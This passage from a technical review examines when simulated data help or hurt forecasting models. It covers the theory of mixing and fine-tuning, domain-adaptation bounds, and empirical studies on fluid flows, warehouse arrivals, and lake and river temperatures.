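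Training a model step by step does not remove the bias either. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse a linear model that learns from shuffled real and synthetic examples, one at a time. Both sources have the same input distribution, but different rules connect input to output. If a fraction *p* of the examples is synthetic, then even with unlimited data of both kinds, the error stays above the best possible by an amount proportional to *p*² times the squared mismatch between the rules. In a test with 5,000 coefficients and 50,000 examples, the error rose roughly in proportion to *p*². Li and Zou also find that mixing can harm larger models more, because a small model cannot represent the whole mismatch.

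When the model trained on all the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards, the floor disappeared. This result assumes that the real data also grow without limit, so it does not support adding simulated data to a small, fixed real set.

### Choosing the weight without knowing the bias

The best weight depends on *b*, which can be estimated well only from many real readings. The gap between the simulator's answer and the average of 10 real readings has a standard error of 0.32 °C, too large to detect a bias of 0.2 °C. With 1,000 readings the standard error falls to 0.03 °C, small enough to detect the bias, but the best weight on the simulator's answer is then only 2.4%. Subtracting the estimated bias from the simulator's answer doesn't help, because the result is just the average of the real readings. A correction can help only if the same bias affects many quantities, as when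 one badly placed sensor shifts every reading by the same amount.

Choosing how much weight to give simulated data is easier when a model estimates many quantities at once. Jain and colleagues relate this to Stein's paradox, in which shifting three or more estimated averages slightly towards an arbitrary point lowers their total expected error. The right size for the shift can be estimated from the data, and even a bad simulator can supply the point. In one of their tests, they trained a linear model with 500 coefficients on 1,000 real examples and on surrogate data that followed a completely unrelated rule. At the right weight, the surrogate data still lowered the error because they kept the coefficients from fitting noise.

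This benefit comes from regularization, and a simulator should be a better target to regularize toward than an arbitrary point. For networks, Jain and colleagues recommend choosing the weight on the extra data by its error on held-out real data, which leaves less of the scarce real data for training.

*When to Transfer* (2025) takes a more cautious approach for linear models. It computes a lower confidence limit on the gain from adding a given number of source examples, and stops adding them when the limit is no longer positive. This strict test was too conservative for small samples, so the final method uses a looser version.

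### Fine-tuning as a pull towards the simulated weights

Fine-tuning also mixes a simulated answer with a real one, and in a linear model the mixture can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model forecasts how far the tank will cool in the next hour from two inputs, the tank's excess temperature and the speed of a fan blowing over it. Training on simulations gives the coefficients β_sim, and training on the real data until the error stops falling would give β_real. The plant nearly always runs its fan at the same speed, so the real data contain a lot of information about the effect of temperature but hardly any about the effect of fan speed.

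For each input, let *s* be the sum of its squared deviations from its average in the real data. If the two inputs vary independently, the variance of a coefficient in β_real is σ²/*s*, so *s* does the job that the number of readings did in the tank example. Each update of gradient descent with step size η closes a fraction η*s* of the remaining distance to β_real. After *t* updates from the simulated start, each coefficient is

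$$\beta_t = (1-\eta s)^t\,\beta_{sim} + \big[1-(1-\eta s)^t\big]\,\beta_{real}$$

Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021) prove this for any number of inputs in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*. When the inputs are correlated, the same formula applies to the combinations of them given by the eigenvectors of the matrix *X*ᵀ*X* built from the real inputs.

The simulator's share of each fitted coefficient is (1 − η*s*)^*t*, which shrinks slowly with *t* when *s* is small. Let *s* be 100 for temperature and 1 for the fan, with η = 0.001, a noise variance of 1 and a simulator bias of 0.2 in each coefficient.

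| Updates on real data | Simulator's share, temperature | Simulator's share, fan | Squared error, temperature | Squared error, fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.985 | 0.0080 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

After 15 updates, both coefficients are better than in either starting set. The formula for *w*\* gives ideal shares of 0.20 and 0.96, so early stopping comes close to the best mixture for both. After 1,000 updates, the temperature coefficient is back to its real-only value, and the fan coefficient has become noisy because the data barely constrain it. This noise has little effect on the forecast while the fan runs at its usual speed, but it makes the forecast inaccurate when the speed changes.

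An explicit penalty has nearly the same effect. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned image classifiers with an added cost for moving away from the pretrained weights. For the linear model the quantity to minimize is

$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \mu\,\|\beta - \beta_{sim}\|^2$$

and the simulator's share of each coefficient becomes μ/(*s* + μ). Setting μ = σ²/*b*² = 25 gives shares of 0.20 and 0.96, exactly the ideal ones.

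Early stopping is closely linked to such a penalty in general. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent in very small steps with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. If the training time is the inverse of the penalty strength, the expected error of the coefficients under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under the penalty. Gradient descent starts from zero in the paper, but the result also applies to the fine-tuning problem if each coefficient is measured from its simulated value.

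Deep networks behave only roughly like the linear model. In the linear model, the real data determine fixed directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. With enough real examples, they also determine a single best answer, so unlimited fine-tuning removes all of the simulator's influence. In a deep network, every update also changes the internal features, and two starting points can lead to different final networks that fit the real data equally well. A deep network may therefore retain something it learned from the simulator after long training, or lose something useful in the first few updates.

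### When pretraining is worse than a fresh start

Pretraining replaces a random starting point with a simulated one, so it helps if the simulated one is better. Li and Zou make this exact for a model with one coefficient. Let the true coefficient be θ, the initial one *w*₀, the simulator's error δ, and the noise variance in its *M* examples σ₂². If both models then make the same updates on the same real data, pretraining gives a lower expected error exactly when

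$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{M} < (w_0 - \theta)^2$$

Adding simulated examples shrinks the second term but not the first. If the true coefficient is 1 and training from scratch starts at 0, a simulator with plenty of data helps as long as its coefficient is between 0 and 2, so even a very inaccurate simulator can help. If training from scratch starts at 0.9 instead, perhaps because the model's designer built in a sensible default, a simulator with a coefficient of 1.2 causes negative transfer.

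This condition does not depend on the number of real examples. That number affects only the size of the gain or loss, which shrinks with every real update. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, finds the same independence in linear models with more coefficients than examples, when all inputs vary equally and independently. With noise-free source data, transfer helps if the true coefficients are closer to the source coefficients than to zero, whether there are 10 real examples or 10,000.

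Hedges also shows that the best source model for transfer is usually not the most accurate one on its own data. When the two tasks agree only partly, the source model needs more coefficient shrinkage than would minimize its own test error. This suggests that error on held-out simulations is a poor guide to which pretrained network to fine-tune.

In both conditions, the pretrained model is compared with one particular baseline, and a weak baseline makes negative transfer look rare. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, a model trained only on the target data with the best possible penalty on coefficient size. Using pretrained models that are too noisy or too different from the target gives worse results than this baseline, regardless of model size.

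Transfer can also improve some of a model's forecasts and worsen others. Obst and colleagues derive the gain from transfer for each new input. It rises with the noise in the real data and falls with the distance between the true coefficients of the two sources, counting only the part of that distance that affects the forecast for that input. They use this formula in a statistical test that chooses between the fine-tuned and the real-only model for each new forecast, and apply it to electricity consumption. An average gain over a test set can therefore hide operating conditions in which the simulated data made the forecasts worse.

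### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known general result on training with one distribution and testing on another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the tank will cool by more than 2.5 °C in the next hour. Let *H* be the set of all forecasters that a given network could become, and *h* one of them. Then

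$$\epsilon_{real}(h) \le \epsilon_{sim}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

The error rate on real data is at most the sum of the error rate on simulated data, a measure of how much the two kinds of input differ, and the lowest combined error any single forecaster could achieve on both.

The first term, ε_sim(*h*), is the share of simulated windows that the forecaster gets wrong, which researchers can make small by training on more simulations. The second depends on the divergence

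$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2\max_{h,h' \in H}\big|\,P_{sim}(h \ne h') - P_{real}(h \ne h')\,\big|$$

This measures how much the rate of disagreement between two forecasters in *H* can change between simulated and real windows. It is large if some pair agrees on nearly all simulated windows but disagrees on the real ones. The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of the two error rates, ε_sim + ε_real, that any one forecaster in *H* achieves. It is large when the same past leads to different futures in the simulator and in reality, as with the tank whose heater was missing from the simulation.

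To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the forecaster that achieves λ. On real windows, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most the rate on simulated windows plus half the divergence. On simulated windows, the two disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

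### Why the bound cannot predict a particular outcome

In the cooling tank example, rule A assumes the simulated loss of 10% per hour, and rule B infers the rate from recent readings. Both are right on every simulated window, but the real tank loses only 5% per hour. When the real tank is between 45 and 70 °C, rule A always predicts that it will cool by more than 2.5 °C, and rule B correctly predicts that it won't. The rules never disagree on simulated windows and always disagree on these real ones, so half the divergence is 1. Rule B is right on both simulated and real windows, so λ is 0. The bound therefore allows a real error rate of up to 100% for both rules, although only rule A's is that high and rule B's is zero.

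The bound must hold for every forecaster in *H*, so it does not depend on which one training finds. No guarantee based on simulated data alone could do much better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general argument that two real systems can match the same training data and still require different predictions, so a learner trained only on the source data is not guaranteed a low error on both. The bound is also only an upper limit and includes no comparison with a model trained from scratch, so a high value does not mean that simulated data will do harm.

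A second theorem in the same work covers training on a weighted mix of both sources. The VC dimension, *V*, measures how many different patterns the forecasters in *H* can fit, and the total mismatch, *A*, combines the divergence and λ. According to the theorem, once there are more than about *V*/*A*² target examples, source data should get zero weight, even if they are unlimited. In Ben-David and colleagues' illustration, *V* = 1,601 and *A* = 0.715, so the limit is about 3,130 target examples.

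In the tank calculation, the best weight is never zero, because the harm grows with the square of the weight, so a small enough weight always helps a little. The harm in the bound instead grows in direct proportion to the weight. Jain and colleagues conclude that such bounds are too imprecise to show the full advantage of a well-chosen weight.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a deep forecasting network:

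- **Yes-or-no answers.** The proof relies on disagreements adding up, and squared errors do not add up in this way. Versions for other error measures exist, but they have different terms. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the bound is practical only if the same input always has the same correct answer, which noisy sensor readings rule out.
- **Independent examples.** Overlapping windows from one sensor record are not independent.
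- **A limited set of forecasters.** Measuring the divergence from *m* windows of each kind adds a sampling term, 4√((2*V* log 2*m* + log(2/δ))/*m*), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a network with a million weights in ten layers, *V* is on the order of 100 million. With the 36,700 training windows of the Weather benchmark, the sampling term alone is then about 1,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 1 would take more than 80 billion windows from each source.
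- **Measurable terms.** Finding the pair of networks that differ most is computationally infeasible. A classifier that separates simulated from real windows gives only a lower limit on the divergence, and the theorem needs an upper one. Estimating λ takes many real examples with known outcomes, and with enough of those nobody would need the simulator.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on product reviews, training on one kind of product and testing on clothing. They acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical values. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. Still, more distant sources gave higher errors, as the theory predicted, and the weight that minimized the approximate bound also gave a low error in practice.

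Later bounds have had similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 of them and report that none of the original papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. They designed two image tasks in which the training data covered all the test inputs and the correct answers followed the same rule in the training and test data. The four bounds they computed for neural networks on these tasks all came out above 1.

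Some upper bounds on the error rate in the test domain fell below 1 when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose a reference network and measured how far the network moved from it during further training. The best bound that needs no labels from the test domain weights each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the test data to its frequency in the training data. This ratio is infinite for a window of real data that the simulator never produces.

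## Training on simulation alone

No theoretical bound can predict how well a simulator-trained network will forecast real readings, so researchers have to measure it. He and colleagues included a simulation-only test in their tokamak work. Three other studies ran similar tests, with differing results. Networks trained on simulated water flows and flames were less accurate on laboratory data than the same networks trained on measurements. But a network trained on simulated mixing of two fluids reproduced a laboratory growth rate that idealised simulations do not reproduce. A warehouse simulator also gave better training data than a retailer's own records.

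### Laboratory runs with simulated twins

RealPDEBench provides the most direct comparison because Hu and colleagues simulated each of its 368 laboratory runs with the same flow speed, oscillation frequency, angle or fuel mixture. Four of its five systems are water flows: the wake behind a fixed cylinder (92 runs), the wake behind a cylinder that a motor moves from side to side (96), a cylinder free to vibrate in the wake of another (51), and a tapered hydrofoil (99). The fifth is a swirling flame of ammonia, methane and air (30).

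The ten baselines are nine neural forecasters, one of them in two sizes, and dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a classical method that fits a linear evolution to the flow and has no training stage. Each network receives a short stretch of frames and forecasts the next stretch. Hu and colleagues trained every network in three ways: on simulated runs only, on real runs only, and with pretraining followed by fine-tuning. They tested every version on real runs, at operating conditions missing from the real training set.

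They also added noise to the simulated frames to make them look more like camera measurements. The real data has no pressure measurements, so zeros fill that channel. To prepare the model for this, they randomly replaced the simulated pressure channel with zeros during training.

The flame data required an extra step because the camera records light from OH radicals, which the simulation does not output. Hu and colleagues trained another network on paired simulated and real data to translate the simulated data into the camera's signal. "Simulation-only" is a loose label for this system because the translated training data depends on real measurements.

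### Real data won throughout

U-Net, a convolutional network originally designed for medical images, is among the most accurate networks in the benchmark. Its relative L2 errors on real test runs follow the overall pattern. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, and a forecast of zero everywhere has an error of 1.

| System | Simulation only | Real only | Simulation, then fine-tuning | Updates needed in fine-tuning, relative to real only |
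|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 0.2165 | 0.0701 | 0.0728 | 0.36 |
| Driven cylinder | 0.1360 | 0.0555 | 0.0543 | 0.76 |
| Vibrating cylinder | 0.1589 | 0.0583 | 0.0579 | 0.67 |
| Hydrofoil | 0.0745 | 0.0159 | 0.0145 | 0.51 |
| Flame | 0.7290 | 0.5487 | 0.5403 | 0.57 |

Hu and colleagues report that training on real data lowered the relative L2 error by between 9.39% and 78.91%, compared with training on simulation alone. Both extremes occurred on the hydrofoil. The smallest reduction was for WDNO, a diffusion-based network, whose error fell from 0.0490 to 0.0444. The largest was for U-Net, although the errors in the table give 78.7%, so the published figure is probably a mistake. Simulation-only training left WDNO with 1.1 times the error of its real-trained version, and U-Net with 4.7 times. Averaged over the ten trained networks, the error in each of the four water systems was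 roughly twice as high after simulation-only training as after real-data training. On the hydrofoil, three of the ten simulation-trained networks were less accurate than DMD, whose error was 0.0520.

The gap looks smaller for the flame, at 25% for U-Net, but only because the networks trained on real data also did badly there. After training on simulation alone, WDNO scored 1.10, which is worse than forecasting zero everywhere.

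The comparison between simulated and real training data also depends on the error measure. On the fixed cylinder, two networks had a lower RMSE after training only on simulation than after training on real data: 0.0876 against 0.1196 for GK-Transformer, an attention-based network, and 0.0513 against 0.0586 for the smaller version of DPOT, which was already pretrained on simulations of many other equations. Both had much lower relative L2 errors after real training. The results probably differ between the two measures because the cylinder runs cover a nearly sevenfold range of flow speeds. Fast flows have large velocities and large errors, so they dominate an RMSE over all runs, while a relative error gives slow flows more weight. If so, training on real data helped these two networks mostly with the slow flows.

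### What matched parameters rule out

Each simulated run had the same settings as the matching laboratory run, so wrong or narrow parameter ranges can explain only a little of the loss. They may still explain some, because the simulations of the fixed and driven cylinders use a grid with half the measurements' resolution in each direction, and a coarse grid can change a fluid's effective viscosity even when the nominal value is right.

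Structural error and measurement error are the main remaining possible causes. The simulations assume that water enters the tunnel at the same speed everywhere, which Hu and colleagues say they cannot strictly guarantee in the experiment. They simulated the cylinder wakes in two dimensions, although real wakes at these speeds also move along the cylinder's length. The flame simulation approximates the turbulence and reduces the chemistry to 38 species and 184 reactions.

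The measured velocities are also distorted. Software estimates them by matching small patches of particles between successive camera images, discards implausible values and fills the gaps by interpolation. For the fixed cylinder, Hu and colleagues also averaged the measurements over ten time steps to reduce noise. Adding random noise to a simulated frame reproduces only some of the effects of this processing. A network trained on real runs learns from the same tunnel and camera that produced the test data, so it can learn the measurement distortions as well as the flow.

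The benchmark does not separate the two kinds of error, but its frequency error helps distinguish them. Hu and colleagues calculate it by adding up the velocities over the whole field at each moment and comparing the frequency spectra of the predicted and measured totals. On the driven cylinder, U-Net's frequency error was 46.8 after simulation-only training and 23.1 after real training. Adding up the field cancels much of the random camera noise, so the extra error probably comes from the simulated flow oscillating at different frequencies from the real flow.

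A network trained on simulated flow can also match the real flow more closely than the simulation does. Over 200 time steps of the fixed-cylinder flow, the simulation's average velocity profile differed from the measured one by 0.0565. Seven of the ten simulation-trained networks had smaller errors, including U-Net at 0.0314. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the networks start from measured frames, while the simulation is only roughly aligned with the experiment. After fine-tuning on real data, all ten networks had smaller errors than the simulation, between 0.0125 and 0.0349.

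### What fine-tuning recovered

Hu and colleagues conclude that pretraining on simulated data consistently improves accuracy. Their table supports this on average, but not for every network. Compared with the from-scratch baseline, pretraining lowered the average relative L2 error by about 10% on the fixed cylinder, 4% on each of the two moving cylinders and 18% on the hydrofoil. Without two of the networks, the hydrofoil gain is under 5%. One of those two is Transolver, another attention-based network. Its fine-tuning results are identical to GK-Transformer's in every column, which looks like a copying error.

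In 11 of the 40 comparisons on the water systems, the pretrained network had a higher relative L2 error than the baseline. For MWT, a wavelet-based network, on the fixed cylinder, this error rose from 0.0832 to 0.0850, and the RMSE rose from 0.0540 to 0.0584. For DeepONet, which processes the input frames and the output coordinates in two separate subnetworks, the relative L2 error on the hydrofoil rose from 0.0363 to 0.0375. Ten of the 11 increases in relative L2 error are under 5%. The exception is CNO, a convolutional network, on the fixed cylinder, but its baseline errors are identical to U-Net's and may have been copied by mistake. The table gives one number per network with no measure of spread, so a difference of 1 or 2% in either direction could be chance.

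The gain in speed is clearer. On average, the pretrained networks needed between half and two-thirds as many updates on real data to match the baseline's best RMSE. This count excludes pretraining updates, so total computing may not have fallen.

Pretraining also had an advantage that may not be available at a new plant. It used all the simulated runs, including those matching the test runs, so the network had already trained on simulations of the exact conditions it would face. He and colleagues avoided this overlap. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the wider range of simulated conditions and part to the extra pressure channel. The RealPDEBench results therefore apply to known operating conditions that an engineer can simulate in advance. Simulation-only training had the same advantage but still performed worse than training on real data.

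### A laboratory growth rate from simulated mixing

When a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, small ripples at the boundary grow into rising and sinking plumes that mix the two. This is the Rayleigh-Taylor instability. Once the mixing is well developed, the thickness *h* of the mixed layer after time *t* is roughly

$$h = 2\,\alpha A g\,t^2$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *A* is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum, and α is a growth coefficient. Most laboratory experiments give an α of about 0.06 to 0.07, while idealised simulations give 0.02 to 0.03. A layer with α = 0.07 is 3.5 times as thick as one with α = 0.02 at the same moment.

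Physicists have debated the cause of this disagreement for decades, and the leading explanation is a difference in starting conditions. Idealised simulations begin with fine ripples, which must merge before large plumes can form. In the laboratory, a sliding barrier separates the fluids, and pulling it out creates large-scale motion that grows immediately.

Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, used this disagreement to test transfer. They started from Walrus, a network pretrained on simulations of many kinds of fluid and other continuous media, but not on Rayleigh-Taylor flows. They first fine-tuned it on three 3D simulations of the instability, then used rollout to forecast another simulation with a different random starting pattern. The forecast closely matched the simulated layer's thickness,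 and its α settled at about 0.02, as the simulation's did. Fine-tuning on a single simulation was enough to reproduce most of the large-scale structure.

The laboratory recordings are two-dimensional slices through the flow, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Walrus on ten two-dimensional slices of one simulation. They gave it the first two frames of each of three laboratory recordings and had it forecast the rest. At first the forecast growth did not match the measurements, but the growth rate α later rose into the range of the recordings, near 0.07. When they started the same network from simulated frames, α settled near 0.02. Walrus had therefore not simply memorised the growth rate of its training simulations.

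Two further checks support this result. Walrus without the Rayleigh-Taylor fine-tuning produced unstable rollouts from the same laboratory frames, so the simulations of the instability were necessary for stable ones. Versions that received one, two or three starting frames all gave a higher late α from laboratory frames than from simulated ones, including the one-frame version, which had no direct information about how the barrier was moving.

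The study does not measure a sim-to-real gap, because it has no network trained only on laboratory data for comparison. It covers only three recordings and evaluates each forecast by one number for the whole layer, its growth rate, which can be right even when every plume is in the wrong place. The controls also do not show whether Walrus's layers grew faster only because of the large-scale motion in the starting frames or also because of the camera noise in them. A run from simulated frames with laboratory-like noise would help distinguish these possibilities.

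Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on two other laboratory recordings, using a learning rate 50 times smaller than before. The early forecasts on the same three test recordings improved considerably, while the late growth rate stayed roughly the same. The simulated slices contained no barrier, so the network could learn this early stage only from real data.

### A warehouse simulator against old records

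Wang and colleagues forecast how much stock will arrive at a retailer's warehouses each week. Arrivals depend on the retailer's ordering policy, a program that decides how much of each product to buy. When the retailer introduces a new policy, all its records come from older policies. A simulator supplies the missing data by running the new policy on past weeks.

This is not a physics simulator. It replays the demand, prices and delivery times that actually occurred, lets the new policy place its orders, and updates the stock of each product:

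$$I_t = \max(I_{t-1} + J_t - D_t,\ 0)$$

Here *I* is the stock at the end of a week, *J* the arrivals from earlier orders and *D* the demand. Wang and colleagues also gave the policy a cost for each arriving unit, which planners can raise to discourage orders when the warehouses are full. They ran the simulator with many cost schedules and trained the forecaster to predict total arrivals for any proposed schedule.

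Even when the simulator replayed real demand, its weekly arrival totals were off by an average of 13.2% in one deployment and 11.8% in another. It was much less accurate for single products. Regressing real on simulated arrivals for each product and week gives a slope of 0.67 and an R² of 0.47, where a perfect simulator would give 1 for both. If the simulator overstated every product's arrivals by the factor this slope suggests, its totals would be about 50% too high. Its totals are much closer than that, so many of the errors for single products must cancel out.

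Wang and colleagues also traced the errors to the simulated orders and arrivals. The stock equation is sound, because it reproduced the real stock levels with an R² of 0.95 when they put in real orders, arrivals and sales. One possible cause of the errors is that the simulator leaves out practical limits that change real orders after the policy has placed them.

### Checking the forecaster before testing transfer

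Before testing the forecaster on real data, Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated weeks it had not trained on. Its mean absolute percentage error (the average error as a percentage of the true value) was 9.1% to 11.9%, depending on the deployment and how far ahead it forecast. The same network trained and tested on real historical data had an error of 11.5% to 11.9%, so it learned to forecast simulated data about as well as real data.

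Testing the network on new simulated data first makes a later failure on real data easier to interpret. If the network cannot forecast new simulated data, a poor result on real data may only mean that the network was too small, that training stopped too early or that the simulated series were too noisy to predict. If it forecasts simulated data well and real data badly, the difference between the two sources is the likely cause. The test takes little effort because the simulator can supply as many test series as needed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did the equivalent by forecasting an unseen simulation first.

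### The result on two real deployments

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on two past deployments of new ordering policies: a year-long randomised trial with about 20,000 products and a three-month deployment of a different policy with about 100,000. For each, they trained the same network once on simulations of the new policy and once on real records from before the change, then compared both sets of forecasts with the arrivals that followed. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors.

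| Forecast horizon | First deployment, simulator | First deployment, old records | Second deployment, simulator | Second deployment, old records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 13.3 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 25.6 |
| 2 weeks | 11.7 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 27.8 |
| 3 weeks | 13.2 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| 4–10 weeks | 14.8 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 25.2 |

The simulator-trained network had the lower error in all eight comparisons. In the first deployment its error was 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points lower, and the two networks' 95% intervals (about ±3 points each) overlap. In the second it was 12.5 to 18.7 points lower. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise, although three months provide only about a dozen weekly starting points, and forecasts from neighbouring weeks share many of the same outcomes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the old records were less useful in the second deployment because its policy differed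 more from the previous ones.

Once the new policy had run for four weeks, the forecasts were corrected with a straight line fitted to the real results so far. This correction requires estimating only a slope and an offset. The largest improvement was in the second deployment, from 9.4% to 6.9% at the three-week horizon, but the correction did not help at every horizon.

This study cannot show that simulated data are better than real data for the same policy, because no such real data existed before the launch. It also covers only one simulator. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate, but they do not settle which kinds of accuracy matter.

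### What might separate the cases

One difference between the studies is how closely the real training data matched the test conditions. In RealPDEBench, the real training runs came from the same tunnel and camera as the test runs, and only the operating conditions differed. In the warehouse study, the real records described a policy that the retailer had stopped using, so they were also out of distribution. A simulator with a 13% error can be the better source when the real data is further from the conditions that the network will face. The Rayleigh-Taylor study did not compare simulated training data with real training data, so its success does not contradict the losses in RealPDEBench.

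The studies also scored different quantities. Hu and colleagues scored the velocity at every point of the flow, while Wang and colleagues scored a total over thousands of products, in which many errors cancel out. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored the growth of a whole layer. RealPDEBench suggests that the choice matters, because several of its simulation-trained networks predicted the average velocity profile better than the simulation did but did much worse on pointwise error. A network trained only on simulation may therefore be good enough to forecast the weekly load on a warehouse but useless for predicting the next reading of one sensor.

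A third difference may be where the simulator was wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations used the right kind of physics with the wrong starting conditions, and the laboratory frames supplied better ones at test time. In the warehouse, real demand and delivery times carried much of the information, and the stock equation was nearly exact. Real inputs were not enough in RealPDEBench, where the networks also started every forecast from measured frames, but those frames did not make up for errors in how the simulated flow develops.

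None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time. The first could be tested directly with RealPDEBench by training one network on real runs at low flow speeds and another on simulated runs at high speeds, then testing both on real runs at high speeds. If the network trained on simulated runs forecasts better, the age and origin of the real data matter more than the simulator's flaws. Hu and colleagues list tests far outside the training conditions as future work.

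## Pretraining on simulation, then fine-tuning on real data

In most of the RealPDEBench comparisons, pretraining on simulated flows lowered the error. But Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on one fixed set of real runs, so their results do not show how the gain changes with the amount of real data. They also did not compare test runs that resemble the real training data with test runs that do not. Studies of lakes, rivers, weather and fusion have varied the amount of real data, its similarity to the test data, or both.

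### Early gains on lakes and rivers

Much of the hope for pretraining comes from hydrology, where a few sites have long records and most have almost none. Fewer than 1% of the lakes that the US Geological Survey studies have temperature readings from 100 or more days.

Jia, Willard and colleagues (*Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, 2020) predicted the daily water temperature at each depth of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from the weather. They pretrained a recurrent network on the output of a standard lake simulator with default parameters, which had a root-mean-square error of 2.95 °C, then fine-tuned the network on random subsets of 8,037 real readings. Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues (*Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems*, 2024) used the same approach for seven-day forecasts of river flow in 14 catchments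 in the north-central United States, with a simulator that the National Weather Service uses. They scored forecasts by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observations. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the average scores 0.

| Task and score | Real data | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake temperature, RMSE in °C (lower is better) | 16 readings | 4.11 | 2.06 |
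| | about 160 readings | 2.15 | 1.59 |
| | about 1,600 readings | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| | 8,037 readings | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| River flow, mean efficiency (higher is better) | half a year | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| | 1 year | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | 2 years | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| | 10 years | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With 16 readings, pretraining halved the error on the lake, and the pretrained network was slightly better than a network trained from scratch on ten times as many readings. With all the readings, the gain was 6%, little more than the variation between repeated runs. On the rivers, pretraining plus two years of data almost matched ten years of data alone, and with ten years, pretraining added nothing. The bias-variance calculation predicts this pattern, in which a simulator is equivalent to a fixed number of extra real readings.

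Neither simulator was very accurate. The river simulator's efficiency averaged 0.53, and the pretrained network exceeded that after fine-tuning on half a year of real data. On the lake, the network was more accurate than the simulator even before fine-tuning, with an error of 2.46 °C against 2.95 °C. The simulator represents the lake as layers that split and merge, which creates temperature swings in deep water that the real lake does not have. The network did not reproduce these swings, and its predictions were smoother and more accurate.

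Simulated data can also improve forecasts more than real data from other sites. When Ghosh and colleagues trained one network on all their catchments together, the median efficiency with one year of data per river rose from 0.42 to 0.49. Pretraining on simulations raised it to 0.77.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on the network. *Physics-Guided Recurrent Graph Model for Predicting Flow and Temperature in River Networks* (Jia, Zwart and colleagues, 2020) studied 42 connected river segments in the Delaware basin. Pretraining cut an ordinary recurrent network's error in predicting water temperature by 13% when the network was then trained on 0.1% of the real readings, by 5% with 2% of them and by 7% with all of them. For the paper's own network, which passes information from upstream segments to downstream ones, the reductions were 10%, 10% and 0.1%. With all the readings, pretraining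 barely helped this network because it could learn the same things from the real data alone.

Both 2020 studies gave pretraining an advantage that a forecaster would not have. The researchers ran the simulators on recorded weather for the whole period, including the test years, and pretrained the networks on all of the simulated output. This is reasonable for filling gaps in an old record, but a forecast has to be made before the weather it depends on has been recorded.

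### Pretraining on the wrong lake

Jia, Willard and colleagues also pretrained on deliberately wrong simulations of Lake Mendota. One used Florida's weather instead of Wisconsin's. Others gave the lake, which is roughly a cone, the shape of a barrel or a shape the researchers called a martini. The errors below are in °C.

| Simulated data for pretraining | No real data | 16 readings | About 160 readings | 8,037 readings |
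|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.47 |
| Mendota's weather, default simulator | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| Mendota's weather, barrel shape | 3.24 | 2.06 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Mendota's weather, martini shape | 5.34 | 3.03 | 2.22 | 1.46 |
| Florida's weather | 9.11 | 2.60 | 1.76 | 1.39 |

Before fine-tuning, the network trained on Florida's weather was by far the worst. After fine-tuning on 160 readings, it was 18% better than the from-scratch baseline, while the martini network was 3% worse, a difference well within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that Florida's weather changes mainly the inputs, while the wrong shape changes how the water responds to a given day's weather. A few cold-weather readings can correct a network that has learned the right response at the wrong temperatures, but a network that has learned the wrong response needs more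 correction. If so, a simulation-trained network's error on real data is a poor predictor of how well it will do after fine-tuning.

A wrong simulated response is not always harmful, though. The barrel simulation was off by 3.9 °C, but after 16 readings the network pretrained on it was as good as the one pretrained on the default simulator. Water clarity, which determines how deep the sunlight reaches, also made almost no difference after 16 readings.

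### Reconstructing a fusion plasma

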